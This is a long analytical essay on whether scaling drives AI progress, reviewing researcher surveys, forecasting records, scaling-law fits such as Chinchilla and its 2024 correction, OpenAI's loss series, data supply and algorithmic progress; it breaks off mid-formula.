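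A proper repeat of the survey would need to ask about scaling twice, once for the techniques established by mid-2022 and once for those established today. If it asked only the original question, a rise in agreement from 17 to, say, 40 percent could mean that researchers had become more confident in scale, or only that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had become an established technique since then.

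## Later surveys and the record of expert forecasts

The best-known survey on scaling since 2022 was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a bigger goal than language processing. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

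Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent were mainly affiliated with academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. But respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world, such as robots). The ethics chapter gives no head count, but most of its percentages are multiples of 1/160, so about 160 people probably answered its questions.

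If the AGI questions had a similar turnout, the 76 percent comes from between 150 and 260 people. The margin of error would be five to seven points, which still leaves a clear majority of sceptics among those who wanted to answer questions about AGI. It is harder to say whether everyone else agrees. On embodied AI, 75 percent said embodiment was important for the future of the field, but 74 percent also said the topic was relevant to their own research. AAAI warns readers about this self-selection.

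The survey also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reason as well as a person. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half, including 24.8 percent who said three quarters or more. The remaining 38.2 percent said a quarter or less. It isn't clear what the percentage measures. It could be the share of a system's code, of its computation or of the steps in an argument, and Claude Code's percentage would presumably be different for each.

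Most respondents also did not define reasoning in symbolic terms. Only 23.7 percent thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4 percent thought it had to guarantee correct results. They seem to have thought engineers will need symbolic methods in practice. A larger majority, 76.9 percent, rated integrating learning and reasoning approaches as very important, which is compatible with almost any mixture of the two.

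Press reports described the scaling result too narrowly. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* framed the question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. The survey question was about "current AI approaches", which is broader than either. AAAI's chapter on factual accuracy describes language models that already used calculators, databases and formal planning tools. The question was therefore closer to one about scale in the broad sense, with "current" meaning early 2025.

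### Two percentages that make no trend

In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 83 percent of those who took a side rejected the scaling statement. It is tempting to put AAAI's 76 percent next to that figure and conclude that scepticism has slowly softened. But the surveys differ in almost every respect:

| | 2022 survey | AAAI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 327 authors from NLP conferences | Some of 475 people from across AI |
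| What scaling would achieve | Practical solutions to any important NLP problem | AGI |
| Which techniques count | Established by mid-2022 | Current in early 2025 |
| Form of answer | Agree or disagree | How likely |
| Sceptical answers | 83% | 76% |

Anyone who expects scaling to produce AGI should also expect scaling to solve the problems of NLP, since an AGI could solve them. But a researcher might expect larger models to translate and summarise almost perfectly and still doubt that they could run a laboratory. The AAAI result therefore puts no upper limit on how many of its respondents would have accepted the 2022 statement.

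The harder goal should have raised scepticism, and the later date, which allows for more techniques, should have lowered it. Nobody can tell from the totals which difference mattered more.

AAAI's report comes closer to a language problem in its chapter on factual accuracy, which says most scientists are pessimistic about a solution in the near future. But the 2022 survey allowed a century, and a person could easily be pessimistic about a solution soon but optimistic about one within that time.

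### Panels that ask for dates

Other large surveys have mostly asked when AI will reach some level of ability, and some have repeated a question so they can show a trend. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a smaller survey the year before. The researchers also expected the full automation of all occupations to come decades later, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. The exact year deserves little trust if a change of wording can move it by decades.

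The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which that agreement would come if it did.

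The median expert gave the event an 80 percent chance of happening, and 2050 as the year if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and 2047. Because the experts' date assumes the event happens, their medians, taken at face value, imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s.

A forecast date gives little information about which methods the forecaster expects to succeed. Someone who answers 2050 may expect a new learning method in 2040. Sutskever thinks current methods will fall short, but that a system that learns like a person could be only five years away. The same LEAP wave included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This question was closer to the dispute over scaling, but the institute's published summary mostly covers dates and effects on society.

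An earlier LEAP paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' explanations for forecasting fast or slow progress. It also found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median forecast can make the panel look surer than its members are.

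Two reviews describe the dispute but don't count the experts on each side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats whether existing deep-learning architectures are sufficient as a central disagreement behind AGI forecasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether shortages of energy and good data will force fundamental changes in how developers build AI, especially after 2030. No survey or panel from late 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either the 2022 statement or AAAI's question about scaling.

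A repeat of the survey would also face a problem that few people worried about in 2022, which is that a scaled-up model might itself discover the missing method. According to the AGI review, some sceptics doubt that current architectures could invent the ones that would reach AGI. If a model did so, scale would have been enough to find the solution, but the solution itself would be a new method. A respondent who expected this could reasonably answer the survey question either way.

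### What researchers worked on

Researchers' survey answers can differ from what they choose to work on. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers at length and analysed citations, authorship and language in the field's archive of papers. The interviewees recognised cycles in the field's history but also described unprecedented changes, including in how researchers use benchmarks and in the software they build on.

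Both impressions could be right, but they suggest different forecasts. If the turn to large models is one more cycle, the field will probably turn again, but if it is something new, earlier cycles are a poor guide to how long it will last. Interviews with 26 people can't settle which forecast is right or show how common each impression was.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for cycles in 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

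A field with only four topics illustrates the size of that change. Shares of 10, 19, 30 and 41 percent give a coefficient of 0.26, and shares of 6, 18, 30 and 46 percent give 0.33. From the first set to the second, the largest topic's share grows by about an eighth and the smallest topic's share falls by two fifths.

AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same period. Lu and colleagues also assigned each author to AI, systems or theory in each year of activity, and found 918,862 moves between these fields, 53.81 percent of them into AI. Even if all the other moves were out of AI, the field gained at least 70,000 more moves than it lost. Most of those who moved were mid-career researchers who were already fairly well established.

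This seems to conflict with the 2022 survey, in which 72 percent of NLP researchers thought the field focused too much on scale. But researchers can work on the dominant approach without agreeing that it deserves so much attention. Grants, jobs and software all favour that approach, and a researcher who avoids it gives those up without changing the field's direction.

The study also measures movement into AI, which is a much broader category than work on scaling. A database researcher who starts looking for a replacement for the Transformer counts as moving into AI, and so does one who writes about the failures of language models. The figures are good evidence of concentration but only indirect evidence of beliefs about scale.

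Lu and colleagues worry that concentration uses up the variety that the next breakthrough must come from. They count each noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea. The share of new ideas jumped and then declined after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and again after the Transformer. The number of active ideas later fell below the ceiling their model fitted to each cycle, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. They think too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about large language models.

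Counting nouns can't show whether progress has slowed, since a field may improve its systems rapidly while using the same vocabulary. The absence of a rival to scaled-up language models would be strong evidence for scale if many people had spent years trying and failing to develop alternatives, but it is weaker evidence when most of the effort has been concentrated on the leading approach.

In 73,089 peer reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that a large number of newcomers have started reviewing, and that conferences struggle to match papers with people who know the subject.

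### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

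Some of the forecasts concern FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Another uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need.

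| What people forecast | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, higher than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average of every group | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
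| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Computer-checked proof in September 2026 |

The researchers' median forecast for mathematics was about 28 years too late, because in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The researchers had all published at top conferences, so they resemble the people surveyed about scaling. LEAP's experts had come closer in 2025, when their median forecast gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who had a reputation for believing AI hype,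 had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

The spring 2026 LEAP wave shows how quickly a forecast could go out of date. Its median expert predicted a METR time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

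Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers benchmark forecasts over a shorter period. The errors were still mostly on the low side, but much smaller than those on Todd's list. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters predicted 60 percent and the best system reached 72.6. Their worst miss was on Cybench, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82.

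The misses on that list aren't independent either. Todd explains that AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected a return to the slower trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue for the same reason. Todd also admits thinking in percentage points when progress was closer to repeated doubling, so that going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark was as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

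Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's prediction that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may even be too high.

### How a sceptic can be wrong about speed and right about scale

OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof refuted any 2022 forecast that no AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics before 2050. It is very weak evidence against a separate forecast, that larger versions of 2022's models would never solve one, because training methods had also changed since then.

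In March 2025 Todd argued that four things would keep driving progress through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model works on an answer, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model act as an agent. All four have kept working so far, but only more pretraining is scale in the narrow sense. A forecaster who extrapolated from pretraining alone would have predicted slower progress than occurred because other methods added to the gains from pretraining, which is roughly what someone who doubted that scale alone was enough should have expected.

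In the broad sense, the record supports doubters less, since Todd describes agents as "the next stage of scaling" and reinforcement learning existed well before 2022. But most of the scored questions concern mathematics, programming and revenue, and don't directly measure whether a model's statements are true or whether it serves speakers of small languages.

The forecasts count against sceptics whose reasons implied that models would soon stop improving. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The argument that current systems can't reason well enough for research mathematics is now much weaker. The complaint that models need vastly more text than a child does is unaffected, because it doesn't imply that they would fail at mathematics.

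The forecasting record also affects how much weight to give a sceptical majority that offers no reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that if the claim that scale is enough were false, there would be a 90 percent chance that most researchers would reject it. If they tended to underestimate AI so badly that there would also be a 70 percent chance of their rejecting it if it were true, their rejection should raise someone's confidence that the claim is false from 50 percent to only 56 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If the chance of their rejecting a true claim were only 20 percent, that confidence should rise to 82 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.1). On mathematics and code, the researchers who answered in December 2024 look more like the group that underestimates AI.

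## Does more data and compute keep improving prediction?

Forecasting records help show how far to trust the experts, but researchers can directly check one premise of the case for scale, which is that loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, and whether better prediction brings useful abilities is a separate question.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fitted these curves for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

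L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, when the model has plenty of data. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by about 0.94 when the model is large enough that its size doesn't limit performance.

Neither curve has a minimum above zero, so with enough parameters and data the predicted loss would approach zero. Actual loss on human language can't get that low, because a writer usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose.

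### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind, added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data. The team fitted the formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

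For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4 ÷ 4,868 = 0.0835. D^0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7 ÷ 2,517 = 0.1632. Adding both terms to 1.69 gives a loss of 1.937. The table shows the same calculation with 10 times and 100 times as many parameters and tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
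| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.0174 | 0.0449 | 1.752 |

Compute is proportional to N × D, so each row needs 100 times the compute of the row above. The loss falls by 0.123 with the first increase and by only 0.061 with the second, and by this formula it cannot fall below 1.69.

The floor makes a large difference to the forecast. Around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI fitted a formula without a floor, in which every hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 20 percent. In the forecast here, which includes a floor, the first hundredfold increase lowers it by 6 percent.

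### How to divide the compute

Loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more text. Weng's June 2026 post, *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, treats this division as the core of the subject. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, so 100 times as much compute would call for 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by ten times each in this case, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

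OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's later model, Chinchilla, used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on almost five times as much text. It outperformed Gopher.

Researchers still disagree about why the 2020 result was so far off. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a sensational Chinese account of the dispute, Weng discusses the usual explanation, that the teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors and makes up much of a small model. Suppose a small model has 25 million parameters in its table and 10 million elsewhere, while a large one has 200 million and 10 billion. The large model is 1,000 times the size of the small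 one if the tables are left out, but only about 290 times if they are counted. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising large models at OpenAI at the time, blamed a bug instead in the July 2026 post *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. As Wallstreetcn retells it, OpenAI gave models of every size the same budget of about 130 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate almost to zero by the end of each run. Updates that small stop the loss from falling even if the model could learn more, so the curves made additional data look useless. The budget was nearly enough for small models but too small for large ones.

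Hoffmann and colleagues had already criticised the fixed token budget and learning-rate schedule. The schedule also makes the loss measured partway through a run higher than it would be in a run planned to end there, because the learning rate is still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, so at small budgets a small model trained for longer seemed best. As budgets grew, this distortion shrank, and the best model size seemed to rise steeply.

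These explanations are compatible because both errors push the exponent in the same direction. Almeida admits missing the problem too, because the schedule looked like a deliberate choice.

Wallstreetcn concludes that the mistake wasted years of the industry's work and enormous amounts of compute. Gopher used about twice as much compute as its loss required, according to an estimate from a later version of Hoffmann's formula. That wasted a lot of electricity, but hardware and methods improve fast enough to make up a factor of two fairly quickly.

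### An error in the correction

The later version was needed because Hoffmann and colleagues had made a mistake of their own. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and repeated the fit. A fitting program adjusts the constants until further adjustments bring almost no improvement. The original program averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early.

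The new constants were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two versions of the formula give these losses:

| Model | 2022 constants | 2024 constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2.133 | 2.131 | 0.002 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.037 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.814 | 1.886 | 0.072 |
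| Unlimited parameters and tokens | 1.690 | 1.817 | 0.127 |

The two versions agree almost perfectly on the model in the top row, the only one within the range of the original experiments, and diverge steadily beyond that range. The 2022 constants give the 700-billion-parameter model, which companies could build today, a loss of 1.814. That is below the floor of the 2024 version, the lowest loss it allows at any scale, even though the two versions were fitted to much the same data.

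The correction also removed a contradiction between the 2022 constants and two other methods DeepMind had used to help choose Chinchilla's size. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point moving a little compute from data to parameters lowers one term of the loss as much as it raises the other. With the 2022 constants, the best use of Chinchilla's compute would have been about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods pointed to about 20. The 2024 constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind built.

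A company planning a model several times larger than its last one can therefore trust a scaling law a fair amount, particularly if it refits the law to its own training recipe. Claims about where improvement must end deserve much less trust, because they depend on the floor, the constant in the formula that experiments constrain least. The floor matters most to claims such as the 2022 survey's, which covers all the compute that could exist this century. The claim that prediction is nearly as good as it can get also relies on this uncertain constant.

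The constants also depend on the text. Wallstreetcn describes an experiment by Adam Zachary Wasserman in which a French model reached a certain level of grammatical ability 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one with the same design and compute. The result comes from a single researcher and concerns grammar rather than loss, but it is a reason not to assume that a formula fitted mainly to English holds for other languages.

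### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

The newest public evidence is the log-perplexity (also called the loss) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which Pachocki published in November 2026. It falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the most recent model. If these are losses per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to about 45 percent.

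Most of the fall is recent. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the series and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Their organisation, METR, puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A wide range is unsurprising with only 13 models since 2022.

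Raschka takes the series as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, which seems right for OpenAI's loss on this test. But the chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of scale from the effect of better training recipes.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden change has a fairly mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That would have left time to fix the problems, apply the accumulated research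 and use computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should be measured against it and faults METR for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5's score fits this account. OpenAI built that model mainly by making it larger, and Mowshowitz notes that it scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5, whereas GPT-5.2 was back near the level of GPT-4. Part of the flat stretch may therefore reflect OpenAI's decision to release smaller and cheaper models. Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published in December, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR finds this change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

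If OpenAI was catching up, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent rate. METR's two slopes imply a fall of about 0.19 over the four years from late 2022, or just under 0.05 a year. This average is twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the recent one.

METR's index of model capabilities and a similar one from Epoch AI, both of which combine results from many tests, show no break in early 2026. To explain this, three METR researchers suggest in a research note summarised by Techkoll that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example in long reasoning. Gains in that skill raise test scores but hardly change the loss. If OpenAI's progress came more from that skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indices could have risen steadily. This would explain why the indices and the loss follow differently shaped curves, but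 not why the loss began to fall faster.

The break could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series may not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokeniser and 900 with the new one. The loss per token would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 even if the model predicted the whole file equally well, because the same total loss is divided by fewer tokens. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerated the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

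### A test made of code

OpenAI took its test text from its own codebase. One advantage is that private text is unlikely to be widely copied online. But code is a poor sample of human language. It follows a strict syntax and constantly repeats the same names, and a programmer's next line often follows from what the program has to do. A model could become much better at predicting code while hardly improving on novels, conversation or Yoruba news.

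Ord raised a version of this objection, arguing that companies have been training their recent models with more emphasis on code. If so, the series may partly reflect a change in the mix of training text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether the type of text matters, using 19 downloadable models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all from after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. Models that did well on one type of text generally did well on the others, so Ivanov concluded that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

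That high correlation supports using code as a guide to which models predict better in general, but it is weaker evidence about the acceleration, because highly correlated losses can still follow quite different trends. For example, four successive models could have losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on code and 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.75 on web text. The correlation would be 0.95, even though progress at the last step doubled on code and halved on web text. Ivanov's models also came from other companies, and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong as those between the three broad types.

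So the series is good evidence that OpenAI's models still predict code better with each generation. It is only indirect evidence that they predict human language better, and practically none for small languages.

### Running out of text

The supply of human writing is limited, even though D can grow indefinitely in Hoffmann's formula. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), at Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion training tokens equal about a seventh of that stock, though some are probably synthetic or repeated.

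Developers use up text faster than they would if they followed Hoffmann's result, because they also have to pay to run the finished model. The K2 Team trained its 32-billion-parameter model on about 680 tokens per parameter, 34 times Chinchilla's ratio. With the 2024 constants, a model with about 200 billion parameters trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens would have had the lowest loss for the same compute. But its loss would have been only 0.02 lower, and it would cost six times as much to run per token. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the training of leading models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio.

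The formula implies that a shortage of text would raise the average loss only slightly. A model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a remaining data penalty of 0.036 with the 2022 constants and 0.011 with the 2024 ones. However, the average loss can be low even when a model predicts poorly on rare skills and small languages.

Developers can make better use of the text they have. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of recipe and text. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models. The 2019 collection had only 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while later collections came from much wider searches of the internet and better filters. Their largest experiment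 used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that a leading model might use. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to store poor text as well as good.

Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to train on it more times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but that the benefit then faded. Patel and Han cite a 2026 experiment in which dozens of passes over carefully chosen text worked worse than a larger collection of lower average quality. A better training recipe may make repetition more useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) increased compute while keeping the data fixed at 200 million tokens. They matched what their standard recipe would achieve with about five times as much data by averaging the predictions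 of several models and using much stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. But 200 million tokens is a tiny collection, and nobody knows whether the factor of five would hold at 300 trillion.

Results for synthetic text are also mixed. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models. Web text that another model had rephrased was no better than ordinary web text when used alone, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when there was a lot of data. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave a noticeably higher loss on many kinds of text. Synthetic text therefore seems to work as a supplement, and developers still need human writing for most of the mixture. The K2 Team nevertheless generated close to half of K2-Horizon's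 pretraining text, more than the one third in Kang and colleagues' mixture.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They point out that if it can't extend a collection without harming the model, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, because sorting a fixed amount of text can bring only limited gains. They have no particular reason to expect such a stall. AI systems could also automate data selection by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

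### Ord's complaint about the price

Even with unlimited text, more scale might not be worth the money. In the essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that the scaling laws describe very poor returns, even though people celebrate them as proof that scale works. Under the GPT-3-era formula, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.048), or nearly two million, times as much compute.

At GPT-3's cost per operation, the three models in the first table would cost about $9.5 million, $950 million and $95 billion. Spending the first extra $940 million would lower the loss by 0.12, and spending another $94 billion would lower it by a further 0.06.

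Ord extends the complaint to newer uses of compute. A model learns far less from each operation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because it is scored so rarely. Longer reasoning also brings roughly logarithmic returns, and the user pays for it again with every question. On this view, some recent progress on benchmarks comes from using more compute for each answer.

One reply is that Ord's argument depends on how one measures improvement. If part of the loss is irreducible, halving the total is not a sensible goal, and it is fairer to measure how much of the avoidable loss is gone. In the first table, the avoidable loss halves, from 0.247 to 0.124, with a hundred times more compute. That is still a large increase, but far less than two million times. A small fall in loss may also matter a great deal if it brings a valuable ability.

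Another reply to Ord is that prices keep falling. By rough estimates, better hardware lets a dollar buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year, and better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third. Together they multiply effective compute by about 4.2 a year, so a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years at constant spending. This is a good answer to Ord if the question is whether AI will keep improving. It is less helpful for defending scale alone in the narrow sense, which excludes better methods, because hardware by itself would take nearly 14 years to deliver the same increase.

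That is still short compared with the 2022 survey's time limit. If hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year until 2100, a dollar would buy tens of billions of times as much computation as it does now, but nobody has good reason to expect that trend to last 74 years.

Some of Ord's readers reply that the overall trend may be a series of separate curves that each flatten in turn. They note that progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing in 2023, and that reinforcement learning and long reasoning then became the main sources of improvement. This is a reasonable ground for optimism about AI, but readers who argue this way largely concede Ord's point about any one method.

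### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a chart of loss against training compute for a series of models built with the same recipe and mixture of text, up to the largest runs a company can afford. The company would publish its prediction for each model before training it. If losses stayed on the curve through another hundredfold increase in compute, they would support the premise about as strongly as any experiment could. The floor on loss would still be uncertain, but within a considerably narrower range.

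The test text should include ordinary writing in many languages, all newer than the training data, with a separate loss for each language. Measuring loss per byte would keep results comparable when tokenisers change. To find out how much synthetic or repeated text can add, an experimenter could train large models that differ only in how much of the new human text is replaced with one or the other, and compare their losses on fresh human writing.

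If OpenAI keeps publishing the series, its next few models will help show which explanation of the 2026 acceleration is right. If gw is right about the backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that backlog. At the recent rate, the loss would fall by another 0.16 by the end of 2027, to about 0.64.

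## How much progress came from scale and how much from new methods

OpenAI's loss series can't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better recipes. To separate the two, researchers pick a result, such as a certain loss or test score, and compare the amount of compute required to reach it with recipes from different years. If a 2024 recipe takes 10²¹ operations and a 2025 recipe takes 2 × 10²⁰, methods have improved fivefold in a year. This ratio is the usual measure of algorithmic progress, and it covers everything except the number of operations, including the network design, the training algorithm and the choice of text.

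### From three to sixty times a year

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ho and colleagues found the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.83 each year and about 22,000 over the whole period. Over the same period, developers increased the compute they used about ten-million-fold. In powers of ten, methods contributed 4.3 and compute 7, so methods account for 38 percent of the total.

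Newer models are usually also larger, so it is hard to tell statistically with this approach whether an improvement came from new methods or from scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for such biases might cut the estimate by about a factor of ten. That would leave a factor of 2,200, or roughly a doubling each year for 11 years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single score for capability, which they estimated from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They assumed that

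score = σ(α(C − D))

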